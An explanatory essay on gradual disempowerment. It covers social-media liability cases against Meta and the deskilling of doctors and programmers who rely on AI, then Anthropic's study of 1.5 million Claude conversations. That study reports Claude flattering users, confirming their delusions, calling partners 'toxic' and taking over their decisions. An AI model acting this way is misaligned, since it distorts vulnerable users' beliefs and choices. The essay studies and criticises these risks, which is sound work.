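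The table applies the rule to an imaginary teenager who uses one app heavily and has other troubles too.

| What would have happened without the app | Is the app a substantial factor? |
|---|---|
| She would have been clearly less ill | Yes, even if she would still have been ill |
| She would have been a tiny bit less ill | Probably not, because its contribution was trivial |
| She would have been just as ill, because the app did nothing to her | No |
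| She would have been just as ill, because a second app she used was also enough to cause it | Possibly, under an exception for independent causes that are each sufficient |

The last row resembles a case in which two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. A strict but-for test would excuse whoever started each fire, so courts make an exception. It is less clear how they should treat an app when the teenager would otherwise have used a different one. In the large deactivation experiment, people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. A company could therefore argue that its users would only have gone to a rival, but if every company could use that argument, none would be responsible.

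The second row matters most for gradual disempowerment. A torturer who adds one notch in a thousand and a small accountancy firm that stops training juniors each make a trivial contribution. The substantial-factor test works against a few large contributors whose effects overlap, but under it small contributors can still use the excuse that Elga tried to take away. K.G.M. could use the test because each company had made all its design decisions itself, and those decisions together were far from trivial.

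The older instruction used the term "proximate cause", and jurors could take "proximate" to mean nearest in time or place. In 1985 a 12-year-old boy, Damechie Mitchell, drowned in a lake. A jury found the family he was with negligent but decided that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of his death. In 1991 the Supreme Court of California told judges to stop using the instruction, partly because of this possible misreading. Jurors who made this mistake could overlook the earlier steps in any series. In the benefits office, they would blame step 12 and excuse the closure of the training course three steps earlier.

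### When nobody knows whose product it was

K.G.M. knew which platforms she had used, but the women in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case before the same court, could not identify the company that had injured them. Their mothers had taken DES, a synthetic hormone prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and many years later the daughters developed cancer or precancerous growths. By then, few of them could find out whose pills their mothers had taken. About 200 companies had made the drug, so any one company could say that it probably wasn't to blame.

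The court ruled four to three that the women could sue anyway, as long as the companies they sued had together sold a substantial share of the DES. Each company would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills that caused the injury. Suppose a company sold 20% of the drug, and 1,000 women each lost $1 million. The company probably caused about 200 of the injuries, though nobody knows which ones. Paying 20% of every claim would cost it $200 million, the same as paying those 200 claims in full.

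Each injured daughter's mother had taken a particular company's pills, and the court used market shares only because nobody could identify that company. Dividing liability this way looks like Glover's answer to the bandits, in which each bandit counts as having caused a hundredth of the hunger. But if a thousand firms stop training accountants, there is no hidden fact about which firm caused which part of the shortage.

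Dividing damages by market share could still be practical, but it is fair only when the products are equally dangerous. That was true of DES, which was the same drug whoever made it. AI systems differ, so a supplier whose product kept human reviewers at work could reasonably object to paying as much per sale as one whose product replaced them.

### The study that Meta stopped

K.G.M.'s lawyers also had to show that the companies knew, or should have known, about the danger. In a separate federal case, lawyers for American school districts used Meta's internal documents to make a similar accusation. Their brief, made public in November 2025, describes a 2020 study called Project Mercury, in which Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen to measure what happened when people stopped using Facebook.

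According to the brief, people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the study without publishing it, saying that negative media coverage of the company had influenced the answers. The brief quotes one employee who thought the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another who compared silence about it to the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes. It also alleges that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that it had worked hard to make its products safer.

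One side selected the documents in the brief, and Meta's objection has some merit. People who leave Facebook know they have left, and those who have read that it is bad for them may report feeling better for that reason. But the same objection applies to every deactivation experiment, including the much larger one that Meta helped run later in 2020 and outside economists published in 2025. Doubts about the method were a reason to improve the study or publish it with a warning.

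A duty to publish would probably have changed scientific opinion very little. Economists had already found that well-being improved slightly among people who left Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections, and Meta's one-week study could not measure effects that take years to appear. But publication would have changed what Meta could say in public. Members of Congress could have asked about the result in 2021, and parents could have weighed a warning from the company itself.

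The duty would have come too late for much of K.G.M.'s childhood, since she was already about 14 in 2020. It might also have discouraged research, because a company can avoid having to publish bad findings by not doing the research. To work, the rule would have to require companies to conduct studies as well as publish them. It would also have to cover studies that a company abandons halfway, since Meta could otherwise have complied by cancelling Project Mercury a few weeks earlier.

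### Many hands inside one company

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Large companies have the same problem. One engineer might make videos play automatically, and another might time notifications for when people are most likely to respond. An analyst reports that both changes increase the time people spend on the app, and an executive with a target for time spent approves them. Each of them has done their job well by the company's standards.

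Thompson preferred to judge officials by what they had personally contributed and what they knew or should have known. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, since that person may have known or controlled little. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, since no individual is then held responsible. He thought it a poor excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing.

A company is legally responsible for its employees' work, so the K.G.M. jury could find Meta negligent without deciding which employee was at fault. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, both testified, but the verdict form on damages had no line for either of them.

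That is a sensible way to compensate K.G.M., who should not have to reconstruct fourteen years of meetings, but it is a weaker way to change what people inside the company do. Meta took in about $164 billion in 2024, so it earns the $4.2 million it owes her in roughly 13 minutes. The threat comes from the thousands of similar lawsuits. Crowell & Moring advised other companies to audit their design choices and record the safety reasoning behind them. Such records would help show who decided what, but a file that justifies every feature against the version before it would repeat the benefits office's error.

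Company liability also covers only the decisions made within one company. Meta made all the decisions about Instagram. In the benefits office, a supplier built the system, the ministry paid for it, and a series of directors approved its uses, so no single defendant made all twelve decisions.

### Society's reaction, and how long it took

In August 2026, Jedlička criticised gradual scenarios for treating people as onlookers while their society slides towards disaster. When a new technology threatens people, they interpret what is happening, find allies and act. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, which makes a "global and permanent" loss of influence less likely. Jedlička thinks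 the expectation of advanced AI could set off serious conflict before the technology arrives.

Social media offers a test of this argument, and the reaction was large. The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. That case was more about sexual predators than addictive design. The jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million, which implies 75,000 violations. The judge then had to decide whether Meta had also created a public nuisance (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). In August he ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million, mostly for the treatment of young people (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026).

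Later that month, during a federal trial over claims by 29 states, Meta agreed to pay $16.68 billion (Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children*). *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (Claims Journal, 2026) puts the settlements with nearly every state and territory at up to $18 billion, and reports that Meta promised to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion in a separate case about privacy and content moderation, and Meta said it would appeal.

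Juries have since had few chances to examine the claim about addictive design. The next two young people whose cases the Los Angeles court had chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with every company. A second Los Angeles trial, over claims by two teenagers, got as far as jury selection in late October. Meta settled with both, and then so did Snap, the last defendant, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). K.G.M.'s is still the only one of these Los Angeles cases that a jury has decided. The companies may have settled because they expected to lose, or because settling was cheaper than risking a verdict, so the sums are poor evidence of how much harm the companies did.

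Governments have also begun to set age limits. Australia has required platforms to keep out children under 16 since December 2025. Britain's House of Lords voted 261 to 150 for a similar rule in January 2026, and a California bill proposed one in February. Courts suspended or struck down many earlier American state laws on constitutional grounds. Jedlička would predict these differences between countries.

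The first jury verdict on addictive design came late, 22 years after Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004. By comparison, the benefits office lost its last competent reviewer in eight years. The campaigner Jim Steyer told the ABA Journal that his side had been making the same complaint for 15 years. Most of the delay came before K.G.M. sued in July 2023, while children grew up with the platforms, researchers argued about averages, and Section 230 kept many complaints away from juries. Once she sued, she had her verdict in under three years.

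The reaction may be able to undo only part of the change. An age limit is better suited to undoing it than a lawsuit, because it removes a whole age group at once. A teenager who leaves Instagram along with all her classmates has less reason to fear missing out, so an age limit can break a product market trap. But the age limits don't change anything for adults, and most of the money pays for treatment or penalties. Nobody is seriously trying to return news, friendship and politics to their condition in 2003. Jedlička's account of lock-in, in which earlier choices make later ones hard to reverse, helps to explain why.

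The reaction also relied on abilities that social media had left largely intact. Jurors could weigh the evidence, lawyers could read internal documents, and state attorneys general could afford to sue. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, people lose such abilities. A court that depended on an AI system to read the documents, with nobody able to check its reading, would be much less able to correct problems.

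Jedlička's better example is the American screenwriters' strike of 2023. The writers demanded rules on AI less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, and won a contract under which studios can't make them use AI or count its output as a writer's work. They acted before AI had replaced many of them, and they won partly because the studios still needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of leverage to disappear. So Jedlička is right that a projection is incomplete if it leaves out resistance. Resistance seems most likely to succeed while institutions still depend on the people who resist, but the social media cases give little reason to expect people to resist that early unless they can see the loss coming.

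### Harm without a victim

K.G.M. could cite her diagnoses, the age at which she started using the platforms and the hours she spent on them. People who lose influence over an institution usually have no similar evidence of harm. In the benefits office, most claimants receive correct decisions sooner than before. A claimant who receives a wrong decision may sue over it, but not over the loss of everyone who could have recognised the error.

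Two of the other cases came closer to a remedy for a loss that many people share. The *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order* (2026) describes one of them, in which a school district in Breathitt County, Kentucky, sued over its own costs. The district argued that the companies had deliberately encouraged compulsive use, and that it had spent heavily on the resulting mental health and behavioural problems among its students. A professional body might one day sue in the same way for the cost of rebuilding a training system. But the district still had to point to injured students to explain its costs, and because it settled, no jury decided whether its argument was sound.

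New Mexico can enforce its consumer protection law itself, so it won $375 million without an injured plaintiff. It still had to show that the law was violated, and the jury found thousands of misleading practices. The director of the benefits office, however, misled nobody and broke no rule. Public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public, might cover a case like this, but a court would first have to accept that people have a right to an institution that humans can still correct. Duties that apply before any harm occurs avoid some of these difficulties.

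The thousand accountancy firms would be even harder to sue. Their clients gained from the switch to AI, and the young people who never became accountants mostly found other work. On the K.G.M. verdict form, jurors had to answer the question about damages before the one about each company's share of responsibility, and they had to stop if they entered zero for damages.

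## Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

The benefits office never tested whether its caseworkers could still decide a claim unaided, so nobody had evidence to show a court how much skill the office had lost. Four medical centres in Poland did collect such evidence about their doctors in late 2021 and early 2022, while taking part in a research trial in which their AI system ran on some days and not on others.

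The doctors performed colonoscopies, passing a camera through the large bowel to look for cancer and for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. Their performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates tend to develop fewer cancers later. The AI system analysed the camera's picture during the examination and marked possible growths on the screen, while the doctor steered the camera and decided what to remove.

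*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the three months before the system arrived with the three months after. The study left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the system arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The table shows the detection rates.

| | AI off | AI on |
|---|---|---|
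| Before the system arrived | 28.4% (226 of 795) | – |
| After it arrived | 22.4% (145 of 648) | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

Without AI, the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which would mean 60 fewer people with a detected adenoma among a thousand similar patients. Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They still found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before (roughly six per hundred examinations), so they seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous growths.

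### Three points better or three points worse

Each use of the system was acceptable on its own. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. The rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received an AI device and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. A Polish doctor who turned the system off to protect her skills would probably have given that day's patient a slightly worse examination.

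AI helps some doctors less than others. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,356 people in places where detection was already high. AI did not lower the detection rate, but it raised it significantly in only one subgroup, mostly by finding tiny adenomas. Highly skilled doctors, who have the most skill to lose, may therefore benefit least from AI.

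In Poland, whether the AI appeared to help depends on the comparison. Doctors using it did about three points better than in examinations without AI in the same months, although a gap that small could be chance. They did about three points worse than in the previous autumn. If the system had run every day, the centres would have had only two figures, 28.4% from the previous autumn and 25.3% with AI. That drop was not statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients, and the centres would have had no measure of how well their doctors could now do without AI.

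Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison groups may already have come to rely on it. That can't fully explain the benefit, because the veterans' study compared hospitals that had the device with hospitals that didn't and still found a gain.

### Other reasons for the fall

The AI ran on randomly chosen days, but the main comparison is not randomised, because it is between patients who came before the system arrived and patients who came after. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so heavier workloads might explain the fall.

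Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of this rise to Poland's suspension of its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed appointments for people on waiting lists. The count covers only diagnostic examinations, so the doctors may not have been much busier overall. But the patients were slightly younger than before, which lowers detection, and more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex barely altered the result, but the patients may also have differed in ways that the centres didn't record, and for more than a third of them the reason for the examination was unknown.

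The figure for examinations with AI is also ambiguous. It was lower than the figure for unaided examinations in the autumn, which could be because AI was helping doctors who had become less attentive, or because adenomas were rarer among that winter's patients. Data from a centre that never received the system could have helped to distinguish between these explanations, but the study included no such centre.

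The rate fell more among the five women (from 37.5% to 22.4%) than among the fourteen men (from 25.2% to 22.4%), though this difference could be due to chance. The centres with the highest initial rates saw the largest falls, as often happens when ordinary months follow unusually good ones. When other doctors wrote to the journal, Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed rigorous trials.

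### Two studies that found no lasting loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
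|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse at the end than at the beginning. Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the researchers from the Polish study, suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and may have kept a habit of waiting for its marks. The Norwegians no longer had AI, so such a habit could have faded.

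The Norwegian study could also have missed a real loss of skill. It did not count the smallest growths, which the Polish doctors may have become worse at finding. The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian study had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a decline. The experienced ones found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

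*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) tracked one hospital in Japan for three years and found that the detection rate in examinations without AI did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the AI system. A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that in the same data, examinations without AI found more large adenomas than those with AI, and invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, the detection rate could stay high while doctors missed more dangerous ones.

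The evidence that experienced doctors permanently lose skill is therefore weak. It is more plausible that they look less carefully while they are used to having help. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI.

### How to run a withdrawal test

The Polish study suggests a general method, which is to take the AI away at random times and measure what people can still do. It is roughly the reverse of a holdout group, whose members never get the new version. An organisation would need to do four things:

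1. Before the AI arrives, record how well people do the work.
2. Afterwards, switch it off at random times, so that the cases on those days resemble the rest.
3. Compare people's unaided work with the earlier record.
4. Keep some offices or hospitals without AI for longer, to see what would have changed anyway.

The Polish centres did every step except the last. A further step would be to check whether performance recovers after a few weeks without AI. If it does, people had mostly got into the habit of not paying attention. If it doesn't, they have probably lost the skill and need retraining.

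To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations before the AI arrives and as many afterwards. A group of hospitals could do that many, but one doctor could not within a few months. The test could also harm patients. If AI raises the detection rate by three percentage points, about 24 of the 820 people examined without it afterwards would leave with an adenoma that the doctor would have found with it.

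Simulation could reduce both problems. Hospitals could test doctors on recordings of past examinations in which the location of every known adenoma is on file, and no patient would go without AI help. Recordings can't test how well a doctor steers the camera, so hospitals would still need some real examinations without AI.

Records of how people use AI can't replace this kind of study. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that they mostly cover people who are already skilled and don't show whether anyone's ability is changing.

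Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes accountants who had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that did not use AI. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 36,000 users of the programming site GitHub. In contrast to the accountants, when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code without it, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks.

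### People who learn with AI from the start

A withdrawal test measures a fall from an earlier level of skill, so it can't detect when someone never acquired the skill. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* calls this problem "never-skilling". To detect it, researchers have to compare people who learned with AI to people who learned without it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar code library. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. This group did not finish significantly sooner than the others. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the AI group averaged 50% while the others averaged 67%. Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place, reports that the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code.

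Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who left all the work to it averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, almost as high as the group without AI. But the programmers chose their own approach, and the more capable or curious ones may have chosen to ask about concepts. The programmers also took the quiz straight after the task, so it doesn't show what either group would remember a month later.

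Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested adults on fractions. One group had an AI assistant for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning. On the last three problems, this group got 57% right, against 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. Part of that gap arose because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could pass this filter by copying its answers. In a second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

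These adults probably made less effort once they had got used to instant answers, since they can hardly have forgotten fractions in a quarter of an hour. Reduced effort may also explain the Polish result. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers got 65% right at the end, while those who had asked for hints got 76%.

The risk is greater for schoolchildren, who are still learning the material. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Bastani and others in which high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. A version that acted more like a tutor reduced the harm but did not remove it.

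### When a lost skill is lost influence

A ship's officer who forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but very little influence. The captain still chooses the destination. If the officer doubts the satellite position, she can check it against the radar, the depth of the water or a visible coast, and the shipping company can replace a faulty receiver. She would need to navigate by the stars only if the satellite signal failed far from land.

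Surgeons have had a similar experience. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues who had trained in keyhole and robotic surgery didn't know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. He says that 15 to 20 years later they no longer need to, because they can handle many complications with the newer methods.

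People lose influence over an AI system when they lose the skills they need to check it, refuse its recommendations or replace it. A doctor who looks only at the system's marks on the screen won't notice what it has missed. A programmer who can't find errors in AI-written code has no good grounds for refusing it. A hospital whose doctors perform badly without AI will hesitate to drop a supplier that doubles its price, because patients would suffer while the doctors relearned the work. The Polish doctors could still do most of the job unaided, so at worst their centres had less bargaining power with a supplier.

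Withdrawal tests mainly measure whether people could replace the system. To find out whether staff can check it, an organisation would have to put wrong answers into a simulation and count how many they catch. Refusing the system's answers takes authority as well as skill, and a caseworker may know benefit law perfectly but have no power to overrule the system.

Individual doctors can't easily protect their own skills by working without AI, because they owe each patient the best examination available. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) put the responsibility on institutions. They accept that doctors will practise some tasks less as AI takes them over, and consider this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is missing, faulty or misleading. They want hospitals to schedule regular practice without AI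 and to record performance with and without it separately. Hospitals couldn't tell from a combined figure whether their doctors had kept their skills.

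## Loss of judgment in 1.5 million chatbot conversations

Many people now ask a chatbot whether a partner is treating them badly or whether to leave a job. How well people judge such questions themselves is harder to measure than the number of adenomas doctors found in the Polish hospitals. In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud published *Who's in Charge?*, the first large study of whether chatbots' answers might weaken people's own judgment. It covers about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, while Douglas and Duvenaud had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year.

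### Beliefs, value judgments and actions

Sharma and colleagues call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. "Situationally" means that the definition takes people's circumstances as given, so a prisoner who understands his position and acts on what he cares about can be less disempowered than a millionaire who is badly deceived about hers.

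Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a local forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. Or she might know about the species, but the assistant subtly pressures her into putting economic needs above nature, although she would not weigh them that way herself. Or she might see the forest accurately and want to protect it, but have no time to write to the planners, so she asks the assistant for a draft and sends it even though it fails to express her position. The same would apply if an assistant turned a supporter of the project against it.

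The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a user truly valued or what the user did afterwards, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, a rating of how much one conversation risks distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They compare this potential to the power of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, and who may or may not use that power harmfully. They counted disempowerment as actual only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user returning to say they regretted sending a message Claude had written.

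### Rating conversations that no researcher reads

The researchers took a random sample of conversations from one week in December 2025 and, to protect users' privacy, had AI models read them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion and described what had happened. Software then grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group for the researchers.

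A severe rating for beliefs meant, for example, that Claude had confirmed a delusion or presented invented information as fact. For value judgments, it meant that the user was systematically handing moral judgment to Claude, and for actions, that the user was leaving many decisions to Claude in several areas of life.

To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus's ratings matched 74% of these 350 ratings exactly and were within one level of 96%. This is decent agreement on such a subjective matter, but one person's opinion is weak evidence of what the correct ratings are. Opus is also closely related to the models it was rating, so it may miss some of the same problems they do. In a separate check of 5,000 conversations, the small model had wrongly discarded about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

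### How often, and about what

Anthropic published approximate rates for each level.

| What the conversation risked distorting | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates of severe cases are the least certain. Moderate potential for distorted beliefs was about five times as common as severe potential, so if Opus rated one in ten truly moderate conversations a level too high, those mistakes would make up more than half of the cases rated severe. Opus may also have rated some severe conversations too low. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the figures as precise, and the figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

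Even a low rate can produce a large number. The exact rate for severe distortion of beliefs was 0.076%, so a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 such conversations a day

Sharma and colleagues consider 100 million a conservative figure because ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users. But they expect the rate to differ substantially between chatbots, so the result is an illustration, not an estimate for ChatGPT.

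The rate of disempowerment potential varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. The overall average therefore looks reassuring partly because so many people use Claude to write code.

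The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which are not harmful in themselves but might make harm more likely. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Severe emotional attachment to Claude appeared in 1 in 1,200 conversations, severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500, and extreme deference to its authority in 1 in 3,900. Some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Disempowerment potential was generally more common where these factors were more severe.

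The false beliefs usually began as users' own suspicions, which Claude agreed with too readily. For instance, it wrote "CONFIRMED" when users described coincidences as proof that someone was spying on them. In conversations about value judgments, it called people's partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". In the clearest cases of distorted action, Claude supplied the exact wording and emojis for romantic messages and told users to wait three or four hours before replying.

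Signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted actions appeared in 0.018%. There were no signs of distorted value judgments. These figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong, and people who have adopted a false belief don't realize it is false.

### A rise that is hard to explain

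Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, but it keeps those that users rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down for longer. To look further back, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 of these rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. They judged every month's conversations by the same criteria, so they compared each month with the whole year, not only the month before. The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

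Part of the rise could come from changes in who rates conversations and why. Suppose 1,000 users rate a conversation one month, 300 because Claude's code failed and 30 after a conversation with disempowerment potential. If better models reduce the coding complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 3% to 3.75% (30 of 800). Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles.

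A shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain the increase, because the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rates rose gradually over several months. The researchers don't claim to know the cause. Anthropic could measure the trend more reliably by rating a random sample of ordinary conversations every month and keeping only the totals, which would not require it to store anyone's conversations for longer.

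### Why approval is a poor alarm

About 80% of the ratings in this sample were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, whatever the kind of distortion, and for conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was below average only when there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, and many of those users had already expressed regret.

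A thumbs up records how people feel at that moment, often before they have acted on the advice. A company that relied on these ratings to detect harm could mistake an increase in flattery for an improvement. The ratings don't prove that users want to lose their judgment, since nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

Experiments can make that comparison. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to discuss personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to use none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks. People with the flattering AI felt better understood than people with the neutral one, found the conversations more helpful, and were more inclined to follow the advice. Yet they reported less satisfaction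 with their real-world social interactions, the effect that Li and colleagues cite, with an average of 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 in the neutral group.

That is a small difference on a secondary measure, and the flattering AI had no significant effect on people's intellectual humility or on how well they felt other people understood them. The researchers had also chosen topics on which easy agreement could do harm. Still, users' ratings of the conversations would not have shown the loss of satisfaction. In a separate test, 54.6% of 500 people who tried all three styles wanted to continue with the flattering one, so letting users choose a style may not protect them.

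Approval can also be temporary. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. They altered one model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and encouraged friendship. On a 100-point scale, people at first found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4. People in every group grew sadder about conversations ending, mostly in the final week, and those with the warmer versions were sadder throughout. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to their mental or social health. A company that tested only the first conversation would overestimate how engaging people would continue to find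 the warmer versions, and would miss the attachment that developed.

Short-term approval also influences how companies train their models. Developers often use a preference model, a program that learns from people's choices which answers they like. It then scores the assistant's answers during training. Sharma and colleagues tested an Anthropic preference model on 360 artificial conversations in which the user invited Claude to take over, for example by asking it to make a decision. They collected 32 answers to each conversation and checked which the preference model scored highest.

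When the researchers picked the answer the preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets, the share of answers in which the chatbot took over hardly changed. It should have fallen if the preference model discouraged taking over. Training with this model would therefore do little to correct the problem but would not make it much worse, whereas training directly on thumbs-up ratings might. The artificial conversations were not typical of real use, and the AI grader that classified the answers was inconsistent.

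### What a single conversation leaves out

The ratings treat every conversation separately, so they cannot show how many people are at risk. If severe potential for distorted beliefs were spread at random across conversations, about 57% of people who have three conversations a day, or nearly 1,100 a year, would encounter it at least once a year. But the same overall rate could come from a small group of people who return to the same delusion every day. If the risk is widely spread, the company should change how its model normally answers, but if it is concentrated in a few people in serious trouble, the company would do better to find ways of recognising and helping them.

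Rating each conversation separately also risks what Li and colleagues call trajectory neglect. If a user asked Claude every evening whether to send a message, each conversation would get a mild rating, even if after two years she no longer trusted herself to write to her sister. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards mostly work on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time, and it recommends studying users as well as conversations.

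The transcripts also leave out most of the user's life. They may not show whether a woman who asked Claude about her marriage talked to friends before acting on its verdict or had nobody else to ask. Based on what users wrote, Opus classified about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence as coming from people with no working support from others, though some of them may have friends they didn't mention.

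Effects on institutions are even harder to detect by rating conversations. A claimant at the benefits office could understand exactly how the system works, know what she values and write her own objection, yet have no chance of changing the decision. She would not count as situationally disempowered. If a caseworker asked an AI to summarise her file, that conversation would probably be rated "none", even if thousands of such requests left nobody able to check the system.

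Sharma and colleagues suggest one way the two kinds of loss might be connected. Before AI systems replace people, people who use AI may outcompete those who work without it. If the AI distorts the values those users bring to their work, much of the economy could drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs. Testing this hypothesis would require measuring organisations and whole societies.

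### Following users for weeks or months

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest early trial to follow chatbot users over time, run jointly by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of three chatbots (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any subject the person liked).

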